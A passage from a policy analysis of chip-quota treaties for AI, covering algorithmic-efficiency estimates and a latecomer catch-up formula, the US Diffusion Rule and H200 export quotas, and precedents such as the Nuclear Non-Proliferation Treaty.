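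A ban on large training runs could have the opposite effect by reducing demand, perhaps so much that the oldest chips no longer covered the cost of their space. But if companies could still sell AI services freely while a production cap kept new chips scarce, retirement at nine years would be a more plausible assumption than a loss of 20% a year. A would then still have 73 of its 75 exempt units after five years, even without a right to replace them.

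## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency: catching up with fewer chips

If a production cap keeps old chips in service, latecomers cannot count on the incumbents' exempt stocks shrinking, but they might still catch up by using their own chips more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given AI capability, and it rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. If it rises sixfold in a year, a developer can match last year's 60,000-chip training run with 10,000 chips.

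### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models of different ages. A widely used 2024 estimate covers 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it as finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three.

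Single benchmarks are a poor guide over long periods, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Estimates of *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share methods and data but differ in size, averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)).

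The first two families give estimates of fivefold and fourfold, but LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues found that figure suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16- to 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the smallest training run so far to reach each level. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A smaller run can fairly easily match a wasteful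 one, so a latecomer competing with efficient incumbents should expect slower progress than the paper's estimate.

Companies know much more about their own efficiency than outsiders do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

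This seems to contradict *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the top models in its data. The difference in dates explains some of the conflict, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

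The compute figures may also be wrong. Kaplan finds that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' recent models, outside studies have attributed too much of the progress to compute, and the sixfold estimate is too low.

### The catch-up formula

If two developers use the same methods and their chip stocks stay fixed, the smaller one trails the larger by

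lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly efficiency gain).

In the four-party example, A holds 75 units and D holds 2, a ratio of 37.5. The table also shows D's lag if the treaty exempts existing chips and lets each party add 10 new units.

| Yearly efficiency gain | D's lag with 2 units against 75 | D's lag with 12 units against 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, close to the 2024 estimate | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
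| 6-fold, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 16-fold, the low end of MIRI's range | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 60-fold, the high end of MIRI's range | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

The 10 new units help D slightly more than a rise in yearly efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold does. So the allocation of new chips matters a lot to a latecomer even when methods improve quickly.

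The two years in the sixfold row are the time D needs to reach A's present level. By then A will have advanced too, because it benefits from the same methods. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the compute it already has. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. With both effects, D stays two years behind A as long as neither's stock changes.

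A's lead is 0.168 × ln 37.5, or about 0.61, on Ho and colleagues' scale. The frontier has recently advanced by 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the time D needs to advance by 0.61 but does not reduce A's lead.

The formula also shows that a freeze can prolong a lead without changing anyone's share of the chips. If both parties' stocks grew 3.3-fold a year without a treaty, the recent world average, chips and methods together would improve about twentyfold a year, and D would be 1.2 years behind. Under a freeze, only the methods improve, and D is 2.0 years behind. A's lead in capability is 0.61 in both cases, but it lasts about two-thirds longer under the freeze because both parties advance more slowly.

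A freeze can instead keep D from falling further behind if A would otherwise have added compute faster than D. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If A kept up that pace without a freeze and D bought nothing, D's lag would lengthen by almost 11 months each year.

### When the leader has to stop

Pilz and colleagues describe one case in which smaller developers do catch up, when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost no room to improve. A treaty could create a ceiling by limiting what models can do. If A had to stop at its present level, D would match it in 2.0 years at sixfold efficiency, even with only its 2 units.

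Two companies have discussed similar limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would instead look at what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems they do.

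Both proposals are meant to pace development, so each limit might last only until the companies reach the next safety milestone. If that took less than two years, A would resume advancing before D caught up. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for example because they have built their models into products that people already use.

### Gains that favour large stocks

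The catch-up formula assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models of different designs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

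A later change in how developers balance model size against the amount of data adds another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale add 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At around 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, D would lag A by 13 years.

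No country planning a national AI programme would work at a scale of 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 performs in about ten seconds. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. But if the biggest gains need big training runs, A gets more than D from the same published method, which puts latecomers at a disadvantage.

Freezing A's chips would probably slow its gains too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. With compute held at 10²⁵, the new methods might produce a model that the old ones could match with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5-fold.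 In the catch-up formula, that correction lengthens D's lag from 3.0 to 4.0 years. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would show how large it is.

### Whether research needs many chips

A chip limit could also slow the discovery of new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Where the papers gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the number of operations in the original experiments and the capacity of the hardware. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing some of these still requires many chips at once. The experiments behind ZeRO,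 a technique for spreading a training run over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then simulated caps by counting how many innovations would have stayed within each. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

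That conclusion may not hold for long. The number of operations used in these experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The data also understate the computing power research needs, because they leave out failed experiments, the secret work of closed companies and many of the later tests that show whether an idea works at scale. However, a shortage of chips might force researchers to use less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly suggests that under a lasting limit developers might invent methods suited to small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

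The Transformer fits both Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, so a small laboratory could have made the discovery. Most of the benefit appeared later, in training runs far too large for that laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments but prove valuable in large ones, so a latecomer limited to small experiments might discard it.

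Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a similar link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress. If a chip limit cut everyone's yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold, D's lag would grow from 2.0 to 3.3 years, even if no one's holdings changed.

A large exempt stock may help most with research. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months and would cost about $310 million at the mid-2025 price, which many states and companies could afford. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the strongest Claude models may have needed more operations, since Kaplan's claim covers only most Claude models. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations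 in roughly a day, so nearly all of its capacity must go to other work, such as experiments and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A latecomer with 10,000 chips could carry out the final training run but not the experiments through which Anthropic learned how to do it.

### Methods that companies keep secret

Those experiments matter less to a latecomer if it can learn the results without repeating them. Mertens and colleagues separate the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat more than threefold a year. Among smaller models, some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as others. The threefold row of the table is therefore a better guide than the sixfold one for a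 latecomer that relies on common knowledge.

Companies have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

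Secrecy makes an otherwise steady lag grow. Suppose A's private methods improve its efficiency sixfold a year, while D has only the shared methods, which improve threefold. D then needs 3.3 years to reach A's present level, and the lag grows by about seven and a half months for every further year of progress by A. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, acknowledges that private methods could slow them substantially, but argues that they still catch up in the long run if shared progress does not stop completely. A treaty may last only ten years, however, which may be too short for them to catch up.

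### Open-weight models and distillation

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a rough check on these calculations. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

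These lags are much shorter than the formula predicts from chip holdings. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a three-month lag implies that the leader has only about 1.6 times as much compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 1.5 times as much compute as all Chinese companies owned, excluding smuggled chips. A single Chinese developer would therefore have needed nearly all of the country's legally bought chips to come within a factor of 1.6 of OpenAI.

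Part of the explanation is that a company's total holdings are a poor guide to the size of one training run. The comparison also leaves out stronger models that the leading companies have not released. Chinese developers have also benefited from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case the models they are trying to match, but how much it helps is disputed. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

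Distillation requires access to a better model, so its value under a treaty would depend on how good the incumbents' models were and who could use them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. If the frontier stopped moving, distillation could help latecomers approach it but would be unlikely to help them pass it. Incumbents could also restrict access to their models, especially if a chip limit left them short of capacity to serve customers. A three-month lag in an open and fast-growing market is therefore weak evidence that latecomers would stay that close under a limit.

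### If the treaty restricts research or lowers its thresholds

Rising efficiency helps latecomers, but it also weakens any treaty that relies on counting chips or operations. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in about 2.6 years. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the ceiling as methods improved and monitor ever smaller clusters. To keep pace, the ceiling would have to fall below 5 × 10²¹ operations within three years. If the draft's limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters fell at the same rate, it would be under three chips after one year and under one after two.

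Lower ceilings would apply only to new models, so incumbents would keep the more powerful ones they already had. In practice the treaty would cancel the access effect, because whenever a better method brought a powerful model within a latecomer's reach, the ceiling would drop to bar the latecomer from training it.

Barnett also expects that governments would have to restrict AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. In the catch-up formula, a complete halt means a yearly gain of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the lag would be infinite, and a latecomer could narrow the gap with incumbents only by getting more chips. A ban on publication alone might be even worse for latecomers, since incumbents could keep improving their methods in private.

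Plan A's requirement that frontier companies publish their algorithms would be far better for latecomers, but published methods are equally useful to anyone training models in secret. backslashN argues that Plan A could accept this risk because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit the methods, and that Kaplan's figures cast doubt on whether they would. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. Nesov is less worried, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need more compute than a hidden project could gather.

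If negotiators restrict research on algorithmic efficiency to make a treaty enforceable, they cannot also tell latecomers that efficiency gains will make up for a small allocation of chips. Latecomers will then have good reason to ask for more chips or for guaranteed access to the incumbents' models.

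## US export caps of 2025 and 2026 as a trial of national chip quotas

The United States set its export quotas for AI chips unilaterally, largely to protect its lead over China, and the countries they limited had no say in the terms. The quotas are good evidence of how governments and companies react to a limit, but poor evidence of how a negotiated limit would work. The first and most ambitious quota never came into force, so its effect on chip holdings can only be estimated.

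### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained effectively cut off. Most countries fell in between, and each of these had a cap on its chip purchases.

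*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, sets a capped country's ceiling at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the ceiling equals about 50,000 H100s. A government could raise its ceiling by up to double by giving Washington security assurances. Once a country reached its ceiling, US officials would refuse further licences.

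Exports before 2025 did not count toward the caps, so the rule fully exempted existing chips. It resembles the version of the four-party example in which each party may add 10 units to what it already has, except that A, the largest holder, would have no limit.

The rule was less clear about replacement. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, had asked on behalf of the cloud company Oracle whether replacing old equipment would use up a country's ceiling. The final text calls the ceiling an installed base, which suggests that retiring a chip would free up room, but it counts every chip licensed since the start of 2025. For national companies that won special approval, the text explicitly excludes chips that fail, get lost or are resold, so those companies had a right to replace chips that their countries may not have had.

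One of three exemptions from the country ceiling let any buyer order up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum would bring in more chips in one year than the ceiling allowed in three. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a company could exploit this exemption through shell organisations, and proposed cutting the allowance to about 300.

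Approved national companies had their own ceiling in each country, which rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Approved US cloud companies had only percentage limits. They had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 25% outside the allied group, with at most 7% in any one country there. For Google, 7% of its stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the host country's ceiling. This allowance would have grown with Google's total stock.

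A country could therefore have hosted many chips while its own companies had few. Approved companies also needed US permission to train the largest closed models outside the allied group, so the chips a country hosted might not have helped it reach the frontier.

### A fixed ceiling in a growing market

If the United States kept its 72% share of the world's AI chips while the total tripled in 2025, its stock grew from about 4.8 million to 14.4 million H100-equivalents. The table extends this estimate to the end of 2027, using the more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

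| Date | US stock (H100-equivalents) | Country ceiling, as a share of US stock | Approved national company's ceiling, as a share of US stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 4.8 million | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| End of 2025 | 14.4 million | 0.35% | 0.7% |
| End of 2026 | 37 million | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| End of 2027 | 97 million | 0.05% | 0.3% |

If a country had used its whole ceiling at once, those chips would have fallen from about 1% of the American stock to 0.05% in three years. The rising ceiling for approved companies almost kept pace with the American stock until the end of 2026, then fell behind because the rule held it flat through 2027. Such a schedule can protect latecomers only if it is based on a correct forecast of the incumbents' growth.

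The ceiling also looks small from the buyer's side. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that it would allow only 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300s, a newer and much faster chip than the H100. One cloud company could use up a country's entire quota by building a single cluster for about $1 billion. If 100 countries had each reached the ceiling, together they would have imported about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

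The limit would probably not have affected most countries before 2028. The Carnegie Endowment notes that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, though it expected India to reach its ceiling quickly. Malaysia had even more to lose, since Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction there. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same number of chips per gigawatt, Malaysia's sites could hold about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than 50 times its ceiling. US cloud companies could have filled some of that space, but Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia already came close to its 7% limit.

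Under the definition of entrenchment used here, the ceiling would have mattered in the few places about to build on a large scale. Elsewhere, a lack of money or electricity would have kept holdings small anyway.

### How capped countries reacted

Many governments objected mainly to the group they were in. The rule split the European Union, placing ten member states among the favoured allies and 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, under ceilings. Members of the European Parliament complain in *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) that this division undermined the single market. The European Commission argued in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

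Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski could not understand why Poland was in the second category and concluded that capped countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". India and Israel complained too. ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* describes the cap as incompatible with a February 2025 US–Indian commitment to speed up building AI data centres.

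The rule gave countries a way to get a higher cap but described no way to join the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment thought a clearer path would reduce the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently. Treaty negotiators who sort countries into classes should expect to create the same impression, even if the lower class gets more chips than most of its members can use.

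The rule would have improved access for some states. Since 2023, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a US licence for any advanced AI chip. The rule would have given them the small-order allowance and a national quota within which officials were inclined to approve purchases. Singapore and Malaysia would have been worse off under the same terms, because they had been buying freely. Governments seem to judge a quota against what they could buy before it, which helps explain why they viewed the same ceiling differently.

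### Who was said to gain

Patel and colleagues call the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These companies already kept most of their chips in the United States, so the percentage limits would seldom have constrained them, while foreign rivals faced fixed ceilings. Oracle's overseas plans put it well over the limits. Data-centre operators in capped countries risked losing their tenants.

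Patel and colleagues expected the largest of the newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and the Emirati company G42, to escape mostly unharmed by building in allied countries and getting licences elsewhere. But special approval involved 19 requirements and the consent of four US government departments, which would have been much harder for a small company from a capped country to manage than for Microsoft.

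It is less certain that the government intended to help the big cloud companies. Glueck says that officials who supported the rule claimed to be protecting these companies from global competition, but Oracle, his employer, was lobbying hard against it. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) gives a security motive, which was to use American cloud companies as gatekeepers so that Chinese organisations could not get chips through third countries. The same companies would have benefited under either motive, and the paper warns that other countries might see the rule as an attempt to entrench American firms.

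The largest hyperscalers' combined share of world computing power also rose in 2024 and 2025, when no country ceiling was in force.

Chip makers opposed the rule because it limited their market. Nvidia accused the government of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reports that the trade associations for chip makers and chipmaking equipment makers also complained to Biden. Glueck claimed the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80%. This looks exaggerated, since Patel and colleagues thought total shipments might hardly change if buyers moved their projects to the United States and its allies.

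Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Why the rule fell

Critics argued that capped countries would buy from China instead. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet supply them. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and China was still importing and smuggling foreign ones. On that evidence, most capped countries had no other supplier, which left them little bargaining power.

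American companies did have influence in Washington. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration turned instead to deals with individual governments. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that such deals were slow, since an earlier one over G42 had taken months, and that officials could not handle dozens at once.

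The repeal suggests that a treaty limiting chip sales could face opposition from chip sellers. The rule let the United States buy as many chips as it liked, but American companies still helped get it repealed because they wanted to sell to everyone else. They would have more to object to if a limit also applied to American buyers.

### The H200 rule

In January 2026 the US government adopted a different kind of quota for chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, which they had previously been expected to refuse. For each model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since that model went on sale.

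*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates how many chips the policy would let China buy. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s. If 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, China could buy half that number, or 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip raises the total to nearly 900,000, about twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. Coincidentally, the Diffusion Rule's ceilings for the 17 capped EU members would also have totaled 850,000.

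A cap set as a ratio of the incumbent's purchases normally grows with them, unlike a fixed ceiling. This cap barely grows, because American buyers had moved on to newer chips and their H200 purchases had levelled off. The result depends heavily on which purchases the rule counts. The table compares three rules, assuming that Chinese companies start with their 1.16 million legally held H100-equivalents, import the maximum allowed in 2026 and add no other chips. It counts each H200 as one H100 and assumes that the US stock grows as before.

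| Rule | Permitted imports | Chinese companies' stock as a share of US stock, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 50,000 | 50,000 | 3% |
| Half of US purchases of the H200 to date | 850,000 | 5% |
| Half of all computing power the US adds in 2026 | 11.5 million | 34% |

The starting figure is 8%, so China would fall further behind under the actual rule even if it bought every chip allowed. CNAS similarly says that the American lead would widen if exports stayed fixed while US computing power kept tripling each year. It also warns that applying the same ratio to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would give China a huge boost. Americans were still buying Blackwells in large numbers, so the result would have been much closer to the last row.

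Other conditions could keep actual sales below the quota. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly promise this, because TSMC's chief executive had said the company's advanced capacity was about a third of demand. Strict enforcement would stop sales to China whenever chips were scarce. The condition would have little effect if it were enforced loosely, and CNAS notes that the administration could also approve sales above the 50% limit. A maximum quota is worth much less to a latecomer if incumbents' orders are filled first.

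Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The think tank CNAS argued that they would erode America's main advantage in AI.

China hesitated to accept the chips. Its customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. CNAS suggests that this kept up demand for Huawei's products and gave Beijing leverage before a planned summit. The 600,000 H200s that later waited in Hong Kong for approval fit this explanation. A latecomer may leave part of its quota unused if it fears depending on a rival more than it fears falling behind.

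### The draft that would have charged allies

The US government also considered extending its export controls to the countries that the Diffusion Rule had favoured. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required US permission for nearly all AI chip exports. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that even close allies would have had to invest in American data centres before buying large quantities.

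The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for review. It gave no reason, so it is unclear what part allies' objections played. A US official told Reuters only that the text had always been a draft. A few days later the department invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and infrastructure for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets the draft and the export programme as parts of one strategy to tighten access to advanced chips while spreading American technology and security standards.

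The investment condition would have required an ally that bought chips to help pay for more data centres in the United States, so its purchases might have done little to narrow the gap in computing capacity between the two countries.

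## Earlier treaties and quota systems that favoured first holders

The US government repealed the Diffusion Rule before it could change anyone's holdings, but some older systems that favour first holders have lasted for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer bind states, which can choose whether to join, so they offer evidence about who will join as well as what happens to newcomers. European airport slots and fishing quotas bind firms, which cannot opt out, so they are mainly evidence about whether new firms can enter.

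### The nuclear cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections, which it does not require of the five.

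The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states is broader than an exemption for an existing stock of chips. The treaty sets no ceiling on their arsenals, so they may replace old warheads and build more. It bars all other members from building any. No published chip proposal exempts early holders this broadly.

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, 18 months after its cut-off date, so no state could qualify by hurrying to test a bomb once the text was final. Governments had some warning, since the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates the first American draft to August 1965. But a bomb takes years to develop, whereas a company can buy chips in months. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a cut-off 18 months before signature would leave about 76% of the chips existing at signature without an exemption.

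In return for the privilege, the five promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces that promise to other states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The treaty sets no deadline for fulfilling the promise. Several governments wanted stronger terms, which an Indian ambassador listed in *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968). Spain proposed limiting the treaty to 20 years, and Burma wanted states to be able to withdraw if disarmament did not follow within a reasonable time.

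Neither proposal made it into the treaty. Members instead agreed to hold a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The extension took away the non-nuclear states' best opportunity to make renewal depend on disarmament. Those states can't easily amend the treaty either, because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

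The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. The 2026 count comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. But the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have their weapons, and SIPRI expects stockpiles to start growing again. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, according to Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

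### Why so many states joined anyway

Despite these unequal terms, 191 states have joined the NPT, more than have joined any other arms limitation agreement, according to UNODA. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. All 25 except India have since joined.

Most members probably gave up little they wanted. A state with no plans for a bomb gains if its neighbours renounce theirs, and the treaty also promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Arms Control Association notes that nearly 30 states are capable of developing nuclear weapons, but only nine are known to have them.

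Unlike nuclear weapons, AI chips are useful for ordinary business, and almost every government wants more of them. A latecomer that accepts a low chip limit gives up income as well as a possible weapon, so the NPT's membership is weak evidence that latecomers would accept a chip treaty on similar terms.

The NPT is also only partial evidence that exempting early holders gets them to join a treaty. It exempted France and China from the start, but neither joined until 1992.

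In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a text at a third review conference in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). An important reason was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president called the third failure disastrous, but members still expressed general support for the treaty, so it is hard to blame the deadlock mainly on the privileges it gives states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967.

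### India's refusal

India publicly rejected the NPT as discriminatory. Husain's confidential note lists India's four stated objections: the treaty did not stop existing arsenals from growing, had no effective link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear work, and imposed inspections only on states without weapons.

The same note describes India's position on the first objection as "purely tactical". Husain thought the argument was unconvincing because the treaty was meant to stop weapons from spreading to new states. Both superpowers had also told India privately that they needed to keep their lead over China. American officials now make a similar argument about chips. A latecomer worried about China might accept an American lead more readily than its public statements suggest.

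China was also a reason for India to stay out of the treaty. In Haksar (1968), *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the prime minister's secretary points out that China would not sign and describes its intentions towards India as hostile. Haksar nevertheless calls Indian nuclear weapons neither necessary nor desirable.

Historians still disagree about India's motives. Kumar finds the decision puzzling and doubts that anyone has established how much principle influenced it. Weiss (2010) is more critical in *India and the NPT*, describing a country that built weapons while condemning the system as discriminatory. Negotiators should therefore be careful about reading a refusal as a demand for fairer terms, since some states may have decided to stay out whatever quota they are offered.

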